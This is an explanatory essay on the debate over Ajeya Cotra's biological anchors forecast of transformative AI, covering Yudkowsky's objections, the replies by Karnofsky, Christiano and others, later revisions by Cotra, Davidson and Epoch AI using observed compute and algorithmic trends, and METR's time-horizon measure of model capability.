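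### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky pictures human-level AI arriving when two lines cross. The computing power people can afford rises over time, and the computing power they need falls as they learn more about how to build a mind. Forecasters can extrapolate the rising line from past prices. To draw the falling line, they would have to know how quickly knowledge will grow and how much computing power a project needs at each level of knowledge, and he thinks they know neither. He compares them to someone who has learned that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, but who can't name a date because nobody knows what the minimum is today.

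His argument has roughly five premises:

1. The computing power that human-level AI needs depends on what its builders know.
2. The system they build will use computation very differently from a brain or from evolution.
3. When two systems use a resource in very different ways, the amount one uses tells us almost nothing about the amount the other needs.
4. By the time anyone succeeds, researchers will have found a cheaper method than the one whose cost the forecaster extrapolated.
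5. Nobody can predict when such changes of method will come or how much they will save.

If all five are true, a biological estimate says almost nothing about the date.

Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge and computing power can substitute for each other, and Cotra's model includes a term for this substitution. The claims about how future systems will work and how methods change are empirical. The history of AI provides evidence about them, but nobody can settle them before human-level AI exists. The premise about resources is a general rule of inference, and it is the only one that singles out biology. It can also be tested against earlier inventions.

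### Twenty watts

To defend that rule, Yudkowsky points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He asks why anyone should draw that conclusion from operations per second. He suspects that comparing operations sounds more plausible only because we know less about how they are used. We know that digesting food and drawing current from a socket are very different ways of getting energy, and he says that the ways a brain and a future AI use computation would look just as different if we understood them.

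In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky says he would study power consumption if it had the same record as computation. AI systems would have to improve steadily as they used more power, show insect-like abilities at roughly insect levels of power, and start to succeed at tasks such as vision as they came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power consumption. He thinks computation has roughly this record. He adds that more power would mainly help by allowing more computation, so computation is already a better measure.

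The energy comparison is also less absurd than it looks. Christiano's ratio has inventions using 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. Applied to the brain's 20 watts, it gives a machine running on 200 to 20,000 watts, which is a sensible guess. The rule is therefore too strong as stated, since two systems can use a resource differently and still need amounts within a few orders of magnitude of each other. But the estimate is useless for dating AI, because a comparison helps with dates only if builders are short of the resource, and engineers could already supply that much power in the nineteenth century.

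Alexander makes a similar point with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The moon travels through space, so the scientist waits for ships as big as the moon. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 200 metres long. If the length of ships doubles every 18 years, and the moon is 350 kilometres across, the date is 2052, the same as the median in Cotra's model. (Alexander cheerfully admits to fudging the numbers. The moon is really about ten times wider, which would move the date to about 2110.)

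The scientist wrongly assumes that size gets a ship into space. Building longer ships brought nobody closer to the moon, whereas AI researchers had been getting better results from more computation for a decade. But this difference doesn't show that more computation would keep helping all the way to human-level AI.

Karnofsky and his critics also disagree about who has the burden of proof. One reader of his reply argued that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence along such different paths that a forecaster must first show some connection between them. Karnofsky answered that this difference doesn't refute the guess that researchers will need no more computation than evolution did. He thinks people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. Yudkowsky argues against this view in the 1988 part of his dialogue, saying that if engineers could match evolution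 whenever they had the same computing power, the supercomputers of the day should have done better at matching the agility and vision of spiders.

### Would an old method work with more computing power?

Yudkowsky's objection that methods will change doesn't depend on biology. Cotra's central case is a network with about 300 trillion parameters, trained for an enormous number of steps. Yudkowsky replies that researchers are always looking for cheaper methods and nobody will still be training AI this way in 2040. He thinks they will either have found another route by then or have reached human-level AI earlier, and that the forecast is wrong in both cases.

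Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computation needed for a given result halves every few years. Yudkowsky takes this to mean every two to three years and tests the assumption on past results. If it were true, a researcher using only methods known before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computation. Someone using the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, which DeepMind developed a decade later. He thinks neither is plausible. In 2007, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the output of 107 separate models. He says the programmers did this because nobody then had a standard way to turn much more computation into much better results.

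Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on computing power in the most popular comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Over the history of AI, available computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour has grown by only a few. Better software also depends partly on better hardware, since researchers can't test a method until they have enough computing power to run it. Shulman would include labour and time in a forecast but put more effort into modelling computing power because it has changed the most.

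Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that forecasters can't ignore labour just because it increases only slightly. Even a constant number of researchers will keep improving their algorithms, so a forecaster still has to predict those improvements. She then asked whether old algorithms could match new ones with any reasonable increase in computing power. Her examples were whether the tree search in traditional chess programs could match AlphaGo, and whether Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that used simple hand-written rules, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

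Mark Xu, another commenter, answered that each algorithm improves with more computing power only up to a point, after which extra computation adds little. He thinks a newer algorithm is only modestly better than an old one within the old one's range, and that its main advantage is that it keeps improving beyond it. On this account, more computing power wouldn't let Eliza match GPT-3, but most of the progress between them still came from computing power, which the newer algorithm allowed researchers to use.

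Kosoy found this interesting but saw a problem for Cotra. If every algorithm eventually stops improving, the networks of 2020 might stop improving well before they reach the size of a brain. The algorithm that replaced them might need a completely different amount of computation. She couldn't see why performance should rise smoothly with computation across such different algorithms. Xu replied that a forecaster can treat each change of algorithm as part of a fairly steady trend in efficiency. He conceded that the original estimate of how much computation a transformative system needs might still be badly wrong, just as an estimate in watts would be.

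### The chess evidence

Chess is one of the few fields in which people can run old and new programs on old and new hardware. Paul Christiano used such experiments to compare Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a strong program from 2016. He chose Stockfish 8 because later versions include a trained neural network, and he wanted to exclude any computation used for training.

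By his reading, a team with the modern program could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computing power than the winner did, and a team with the old program and modern hardware could have spent over 1,000 times less. By this measure, hardware improved far more than software. Better software halved the required computation about every three and a half years over those two decades, somewhat slower than the two to three years in Yudkowsky's test.

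Christiano noted that software looks far more important if the target is instead a modern standard of play, because you basically can't scale the old program up to that level. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, argued that a fixed chess program's playing strength grows only roughly logarithmically with computation, so enormous growth in computing power doesn't show that it caused most of the progress.

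Forecasters of human-level AI are like someone in 1995 trying to estimate how much computation a chess program would need to play at the standard of 2015. They know how much computation current methods need for current levels of performance, but they want to know how much a level that nobody has yet reached would require. The chess results therefore support Shulman's account of the past but give Kosoy good reason to distrust the extrapolation. Chess is also a narrow case, and the experiments measured only the computation used during play.

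### A bound instead of a date

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky grants most of what critics had said about the model's realism. He thinks transformative AI will almost certainly not come from one giant training run, and that computing power is probably not the only obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. He therefore uses it to judge which probabilities a reasonable person could defend, not to find the most likely year.

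| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

He bases the later dates on how plentiful computing power will have become. In Cotra's model, someone could probably afford by 2060 to train a network ten times the size of a brain on very demanding tasks, and by 2100 someone could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. Researchers would also have had decades to solve other problems. He says he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would call that a probability of 60% or 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thinks a claim this large carries some burden of proof.

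The bound holds only if the compute-intensive method would eventually succeed. Yudkowsky rejects that assumption. He mostly suspected that a GPT model trained at the scale of a brain would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, which was not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thinks something fairly close to the GPT design would be a strong contender, given that much computing power and decades of further research, though he doesn't claim that the exact design would work. They disagree about whether current methods keep improving with scale, and no estimate of the brain's FLOP/s can settle that. Later and larger models have provided much better evidence.

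Training data might also be the real bottleneck. One reader of Karnofsky's reply pointed out that GPT-3 could learn from existing text, whereas nobody knew what material would teach a machine general intelligence. Another answered that companies can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computing for a training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years at $100,000 a year each. They might produce good exercises in programming or law, but it is much less clear that they could teach a system to run a research programme, because people can't easily write down what success looks like at each step.

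### Would it come sooner?

Yudkowsky argued that biological estimates give no information about when human-level AI will arrive. He also thought, independently of that argument, that Cotra's dates were too late. His fictional Open Philanthropy objects that these claims conflict, because an estimate that gives no information about the date can't also be too late. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some merit, but he treats the two claims as separate.

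Yudkowsky declined to name a median year, saying only that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. Alexander mentions that Yudkowsky once offered even odds on 2030 in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, though not entirely seriously.

His reasons for expecting human-level AI sooner are about methods and hardware. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, while a chip can perform billions of steps in sequence. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but the reverse is not generally possible. He therefore considers it obvious that a skilled enough builder could match the brain with fewer operations per second. He also claims that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation, although at least one reader strongly disputed that figure. Even if he is right on both points, they only show what is possible in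 principle, not when anyone will have the skill to achieve it.

Yudkowsky offers another argument for readers who insist on using biology. He suggests that in 1960, the only way to get human-level AI from an unlimited computer might have been to repeat evolution, which would take about 1e43 operations. By 2020, researchers knew a way of training networks that Cotra thought would take about ten orders of magnitude fewer. As knowledge grows, the number of operations needed should keep falling towards the number a single brain uses. Yudkowsky calls this a "clever argument" for people who are already making a mistake, and says it gives no good information about timing.

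Alexander thought Yudkowsky had made his argument harder to defend by predicting that brain-based forecasts would be too late. Training a modern network takes far more computing power than Moravec had imagined, so new methods do not always need less. Moravec's date also looked too early. New methods did eventually make progress possible, but they could equally have taken longer to arrive. A person can therefore accept that comparisons with the brain cannot date human-level AI without expecting it any sooner.

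Yudkowsky also denies that doubts about his own view should move him towards Cotra's. He argues that a distribution with a median 50,000 years from now would be more spread out than hers, yet it would imply that AI almost certainly won't arrive within a thousand years, which few people would call humble. Karnofsky partly agrees, saying that people who expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology get no positive reason from Cotra's model to change their minds. He thinks the model is more useful for people who assume that transformative AI is far off and can be ignored.

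### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also cites a joke called Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years in the future. Cotra's 2020 report gave a date of 2050. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge said "within thirty years" in a 1993 speech, although Yudkowsky suspects Vinge was alluding to the joke. Yudkowsky suggests that forecasters end up with a date that sounds reasonable, helped by adjustable inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

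Past forecasts fit this law only loosely. Alexander points out that Moravec's date of 2010 was 22 years after his book came out, and that Kurzweil, writing in 2001, also put brain-level computing 22 years away. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, fitted a line to a collection of past predictions and found that it did not match the law well. When he left out predictions of dates after 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

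Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence against a particular model, because if human-level AI arrives in the 2040s, anyone who said "thirty years" in the 2010s was about right. A better test would apply Cotra's method to the data of 1990 or 2005. If it also gave a date around 2050, the forecast would not simply be moving forward with the calendar. Yudkowsky has the fictional Open Philanthropy claim that the method would give such a date, but he doubts that anyone could run the test without being influenced by what they already know.

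Alexander was also uneasy that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though they required enormously different amounts of computation. A less suspicious explanation is that the anchors all assume the same rapid fall in training costs, which turns large differences in computation into small differences in the date. Their agreement is therefore not much evidence that the date is right.

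### The price of computing

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's result depends on continued growth in the computing power that a dollar buys, and on a few inputs that are basically guesses. A reader who defended the model took his figures to mean that the probability of transformative AI is only 34% if this growth stops and 52% if it continues for about three orders of magnitude, compared with the full model's 78% by 2100. The reader found this unsurprising because Cotra had spread her probability over about twenty orders of magnitude, so three of them should contain roughly a seventh of it.

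That reply explains the arithmetic but doesn't make the growth any more certain. In the discussion of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, one reader pointed out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A leading factory cost $17 billion in 2020. If both trends continued, one would cost about $3 trillion in 2050, or 1.6% of the world's annual output, which is conceivable. It would cost nearly 30% of annual output by 2070, when Cotra's price trend reaches its limit, and all of it by about 2080. The objection therefore affects her probabilities for the second half of the century much more than for the first.

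*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* concludes that Cotra's arguments shouldn't reduce anyone's uncertainty by much, even that of someone who started with no opinion, because the range of possible requirements is so wide and the trends are guesses.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model was overconfident because it treated important inputs, such as future spending and hardware prices, as fixed. Letting them vary would put more probability on both early and late dates, even if the median hardly moved. That matters to anyone who plans around the 10% date. A forecaster can easily fix the problem by replacing each fixed value with a range.

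Alexander changed the inputs himself and found the result fairly stable. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and less to the genome, cut the maximum spending to a tenth of Cotra's figure, and assumed slower economic growth. He also assumed that computing prices would halve every 3.5 years instead of 2.5, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for training every 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But some of these changes offset each other, and with his numbers the cost of training halves about every 13 months until algorithmic progress reaches its limit, slightly faster than the 15 months in the simplified version of Cotra's model. When Hadshar used the superforecasters' slower trends, the median moved by about forty years.

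### Which objections are about the brain?

Suppose a forecaster ignored the brain and asked an experienced engineer how much training computation a transformative system would need, and the engineer said 1e33 FLOP. Yudkowsky's objection about 20 watts would no longer apply, because the estimate involves no comparison with biology. But the engineer might have based the estimate on the wrong method, computing might stop getting cheaper, and suitable training data might not exist. These objections apply to any forecast based on when somebody can afford a given amount of computation. Hobbhahn's objection is narrower, because it applies only to models that leave out uncertainty about their trends.

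So only the claim about resources counts against brain-based forecasts in particular, and Yudkowsky seems to state it too strongly. The uncertainty about methods is a stronger objection, because it makes the brain estimate a poor way to choose between 2035 and 2060, though the estimate keeps some value as a rough guide to what is possible. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano fairly objected that anyone who says a forecasting method doesn't work should compare it with the alternatives, and he thought that forecasts like Moravec's had done relatively well. Yudkowsky's alternative is to expect no reliable warning until perhaps two years before human-level AI arrives. That may be realistic, but a funder deciding in 2021 whether to support a ten-year research programme still had to use some probability.

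Alexander found Yudkowsky most persuasive in arguing that forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors at all and that sudden changes of method are more realistic than gradual progress. Two other considerations kept him from dismissing Cotra's report, of which he wrote, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it." Christiano's comparisons suggested that nature usually outperforms human inventions by a finite amount, often a few orders of magnitude, which a forecaster can add to the error bars. Shulman had also convinced him that new methods tend to appear once researchers have enough computing power to try them.

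In practice Alexander hardly changed his mind, because surveys and prediction sites had already led him to expect human-level AI around the middle of the century. He couldn't shift his forecast far towards Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky had given no probability distribution. Alexander also doubted that the difference mattered much for funding, because donors in 2022 were eager to pay for any promising research on AI safety, whether it would take five years or thirty.

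## How has the biological anchors forecast fared since 2020?

In August 2022, six months after Alexander's review, Cotra moved her median about ten years earlier. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given it only about a 15% chance by 2036. Other forecasters have since rebuilt her model with newer data and arrived at even earlier dates, mostly because algorithms have improved much faster than she assumed.

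### Cotra's own revision

Cotra listed her reasons for the change roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for what counts as transformative. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, for example, AI systems that made the field ten times as fast would shorten that to one year. A model that has to master only one field can probably also be smaller.

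She had also changed her mind about horizon length. In 2020 she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, which might take long-horizon training. She had still seen little evidence that anyone could train this ability without a lot of compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. Programmers have published a great deal of code, and most of the reasoning behind a program shows in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it. She therefore added an anchor for a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of one second. The old short-horizon anchor had a median of 32 seconds, so the shorter horizon alone cuts the training compute about thirtyfold.

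One of the smaller reasons was that her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was nearly ten times too low. Correcting this in the simplified version of her model brings the date forward by about two and a half years.

DeepMind's 2022 finding about training data pushed the forecast later. Cotra's scaling rule gave her central model, with 3e14 parameters, about 6.5e14 training samples. At DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need 6e15, about nine times as many, which nearly cancels the price correction. One reader asked how finding a cheaper way to train could delay AI. Another answered that it depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If the model must be as big as a brain, training it properly takes more data than Cotra thought, but if it only has to reach a certain level of performance, the discovery makes that cheaper. The first reader then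 asked why anyone would fix the size, which is a fair question about the whole method.

Readers also noticed that her new curve rises by 15 percentage points between 2036 and 2040 but by only 10 over the following decade. Cotra replied that spending was growing very fast from a low base and couldn't keep growing that fast into the 2040s or 2050s, so each later year would add less probability.

She expected growing investment to speed up research, but she did not correct her estimate of how fast algorithms had already been improving. One reader had heard from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, that newer data suggested algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year, and asked whether she still assumed a doubling every 2.5 years.

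### Letting AI speed up AI research

In Cotra's equation, algorithms, budgets and prices depend only on the year. Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 in which they also depend on how much work AI is already doing. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, and the added research effort improves algorithms and chips, which increases effective compute again. Each doubling of the effort put into software makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. Investment also jumps once AI can do about 6% of all economic tasks, because Davidson assumes investors will have recognized AI's potential by then.

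Davidson kept a brain-based compute requirement, estimating that a system able to do every task would need about 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He guessed that a system able to do 20% of tasks would need four orders of magnitude less. Closing that gap would take ten years if effective compute grew 2.5 times a year, his starting assumption. According to Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), he expected it to take about three years because AI and new investment would by then be speeding up that growth.

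Alexander reports that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Other accounts give 2040 for the model with Davidson's preferred settings.

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, treats the training requirement and the automation of research in much the same way, but places them inside a model of the whole economy. Simulated investors decide how much to spend on compute based on expected returns, so GATE calculates spending instead of assuming a trend. With its median settings, GATE gives a date of 2034 for AGI.

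### Forecast growth and actual growth

John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025). Alexander drew on that comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report. The table gives the factor by which each quantity grows in a year. Cotra's column uses her assumptions for the years after 2025.

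| Input | Cotra | Davidson | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 | 1.9 | about 2.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | slow growth | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | constant | constant | rising |
| Physical compute (the three above combined) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.6 to 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10.7 to 12 |

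Alexander says the forecast had effective compute growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, the same figure he gives for the observed growth of physical compute. But the forecast's inputs multiply to about 2.5, which is also Crox's figure. Alexander's figure may include the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise much faster.

Her forecast for those early years was good. She expected the largest budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and a dollar to buy 4e17 FLOP, so the largest training run would use 4e26 FLOP. Grok 4, released that year, used about 5e26. Two errors partly cancelled, because computation was cheaper than she had assumed but companies seem to have spent less on a single run. Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, cost about $400 million.

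Algorithms account for nearly all of the difference by 2025. Over five years, they become four times as efficient if the compute requirement halves every 2.5 years, but 243 times as efficient if efficiency triples every year. The largest run of 2025 was about 75 times ahead of the forecast in effective compute, at a level the simplified model doesn't reach until about 2030, five years late. The rest of the gap between 2050 and the dates people give today comes from assuming that the faster growth will continue, or that less compute will be enough.

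### One study of image classifiers

Cotra's low figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each did as well as AlexNet, the best-known classifier of 2012. The computation needed fell 44-fold over those seven years, which means it halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times a year.

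Cotra knew of one other systematic study, from 2013. She didn't examine it closely, but Christiano told her that the six fields it covered were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then slowed her estimate to one halving every 2 to 3.5 years. Researchers can aim directly at an image recognition benchmark, but they can't measure their progress in reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model, because no such model exists yet. A transformative model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment and that some readers would want to adjust in the opposite direction.

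The adjustment contributed less to the error than the study did, accounting for a little under a third of it on a logarithmic scale. Without the adjustment, she would have used a rate of 1.7 times a year, still far below 3.

Alexander thinks the study gave a low rate because it measured an easy task. By 2019, matching a 2012 classifier was easy, and researchers had already found most of the savings available at that level. Later work, which was not available to Cotra, found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and frontier models are used for hard ones. Nostalgebraist quoted Cotra's admission that she had done little research on this input, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

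### Where does 2030 come from?

GPT-3's training run is about twelve orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's distribution. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, closing that gap takes 30 years from 2020, matching her median of 2050. At Alexander's rate of 3.6 it takes about 22 years, and at the observed rate of 10.7 it takes a little under 12, or until around 2032. An error in the annual growth rate that looks modest therefore moves the forecast date by ten or twenty years.

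Alexander says that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers. But the new growth rates account for only about half of Crox's changes.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Observed growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Both changes, averaged over three scenarios | 2030 |

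To get the lower requirement, Crox started from the systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1. He estimated their training at about 1e27 effective FLOP and guessed that they could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had put the requirement for doing all the tasks six orders of magnitude above the requirement for doing 1% of them. Applying that spacing, Crox got a requirement of 2e32 effective FLOP instead of 1e36. He calls this the more debatable of his two changes and admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. He says the prediction would shift substantially if the true share in 2024 was 0.25% or 15%.

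Crox kept Davidson's account of how AI speeds up research but replaced the biological estimate with a judgement about what current systems can do, so the new requirement has almost nothing to do with the brain.

A forecaster can also get 2030 from a brain-based requirement by choosing the right anchor. Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3e34 FLOP, and the largest run of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At growth of 10.7 times a year, that gap closes in a little over five years. However, Cotra also limited algorithmic progress for this anchor to a thousandfold gain over 2020. At three times a year, algorithms would have reached that limit by 2026. The requirement would then stay at 3e31 FLOP, which is 60,000 times what Grok 4 used, and physical compute growing 3.6 times a year would not reach it until about 2034. At Cotra's corrected prices, the run would cost roughly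 $600 billion. Crox doubts that companies can sustain the present pace of growth much beyond 2030. Anyone who gets 2030 from Cotra's model has therefore dropped her limit as well as changed her rate, and I know of no measurement of the true limit.

No event has confirmed the corrected models either. Alexander says that the 2030 date "matches the current vibes", which compares it with other people's expectations. A model adjusted in 2025 to fit what was known then should give dates similar to those of forecasters with the same information. Cotra's original curve gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, so its arrival that year would be unlikely but not impossible under her forecast.

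### How fast do algorithms improve?

The figure of three times a year comes largely from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of 230 language models. Over nine years, better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 20,000, or a factor of three each year. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, contributed a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also reports that models become three times cheaper to develop each year, through better training techniques and better data.

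*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher estimate, that the compute needed to match a score an earlier model has already reached may fall by a factor of as much as 60 a year. One commenter read some of its results as a factor of 16 to 26 a year and considered even that an overestimate, though he also thought 3 was too low. Part of the disagreement is over whether to count the gains from training a small model on a larger one's answers and from improving a model after pretraining, which studies of pretraining leave out.

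The catch-up rate is probably the wrong one for forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, because the first developer to build such a system won't have a better model to copy. Also, if the compute required for a transformative model had been falling by a factor of 60 each year while physical compute grew by a factor of 3.6, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude would have closed by 2025.

A more basic problem is that algorithmic progress may not be a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text, at different scales. The LSTM needs about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Other improvements, such as a newer method of adjusting the parameters during training, seem to save the same proportion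 of computation at every scale. Five well-known refinements of the transformer together reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 1.5, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

This supports Mark Xu's argument in the debate over Yudkowsky's essay that a new algorithm's main advantage over an old one appears at scales where the old one has stopped improving. It also makes the corrected forecasts less secure, because they multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency as if the two were independent. If part of the efficiency gain appears only because companies train bigger models, a slowdown in spending would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and the forecast date would move later by more than the spending figures suggest.

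Crox mentions that estimates may overstate algorithmic progress, the opposite of the error involving the transformer, by counting efficiency gains that come from tuning one family of models and don't carry over to the next. In his conservative scenario, he cuts algorithmic progress to 1.5 times a year, slows hardware growth, and arrives at a forecast of 2035.

### Which critics were right?

Alexander gives Cotra credit for the premises. Progress since 2020 has come mostly from more computation and from improvements that researchers can express as a multiple of it, much as she assumed. He sees no sign yet of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected, but Yudkowsky's case for an earlier date didn't depend on one. Yudkowsky argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first, so AI would come sooner either way. Alexander thinks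 this reasoning was basically right, and that deep learning succeeded first. Yudkowsky's suspicion that GPT models would soon stop improving has not held up.

*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* gives Yudkowsky more credit because of test-time compute, the extra computation that companies began letting models do before answering around 2024. The essay concedes that this feels less like a paradigm shift than the move to transformers did, but argues that it changed how AI improves with computation, the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Progress sped up even though GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that test-time compute provided about two years of progress almost for free but soon costs more than hiring people, so it doesn't change the longer trend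 much. GPT-5 is also a poor guide to companies' training compute, because Grok 4, released the same year as GPT-5, used about 25 times as much as GPT-4. Still, Cotra's model had no term for test-time compute.

The same essay attacks the averaging of anchors. A rough estimate built from five factors can be fairly accurate if each is off by about twofold, because the errors partly cancel, but one factor unrelated to the answer, such as the computation done by nematodes, ruins it. Alexander had defended the anchors by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out, leaving the medium-horizon anchor to set the date. The essay compares this to an economist whose growth forecast gives some weight to the Second Coming and some to the arrival of helpful aliens. Even if the two cancel, a prime minister would doubt the rest of the forecast. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the evolution anchor had only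 a tenth of the weight and Cotra meant it as a very high estimate, but it shows why agreement with the middle anchor is weak evidence for the method.

Hobbhahn's critique has held up best. He objected to the fixed inputs and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did. Nostalgebraist was right that the result depended on one or two poorly supported inputs, but he focused on the price of computing and mentioned algorithms only briefly.

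Forecasters who expected slower growth than the model assumed did much worse. The superforecasters in Hadshar's analysis expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, but it has more than doubled every year.

### Did the report mislead people?

*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* concludes that the report probably worsened the policies of effective altruists, whose movement produced Open Philanthropy and much of the funding for AI safety. It gives no example of a decision that would have gone differently. In 2022, Cotra had written that moving her median to an earlier date should in theory mean more money for AI risk, but that Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more than it could because it lacked people to find and evaluate grants. She expected the new dates to make her more forceful when recruiting people to work on AI safety, so a few years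 of lost urgency may have done more harm than any lost funding.

Some readers suspect that the model did not really determine the date. One commenter on Alexander's retrospective thought that if Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the answer sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had only one good study, and that even a more generous reading of it would have given a date much too late. Cotra herself noted in 2022 that she had an incentive to update slowly, because a large change would make her earlier view look less reasonable, while most of her friends already expected AI soon.

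Kokotajlo's experience shows how much the model's forecast depended on the inputs chosen. He remembers replacing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own best guess around the time it appeared, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked him what use a method is if it can produce 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo said that working through the model had changed his intuitions, rather than the other way round, though he found it hard to be sure.

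## Can human performance replace brain capacity as the measure?

Forecasters can avoid some of these disputed inputs by comparing AI systems with human performance instead of brain capacity. Cotra has moved in that direction and now works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that rates AI models by how long the tasks they complete would take a person. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calls this measure the most useful way she knows to make test results intuitive.

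### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person from one second to more than 20 hours. METR averages the times of the people who succeed. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.

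Models usually pass the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits a falling curve that relates each model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The formula that METR (2026) gives can be rearranged as:

p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)^β

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6. With these values, the curve gives the model an 82% chance on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour one.

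The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes success across tasks of a given length, not the chance of success on each one. On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

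### How fast the horizon has grown

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
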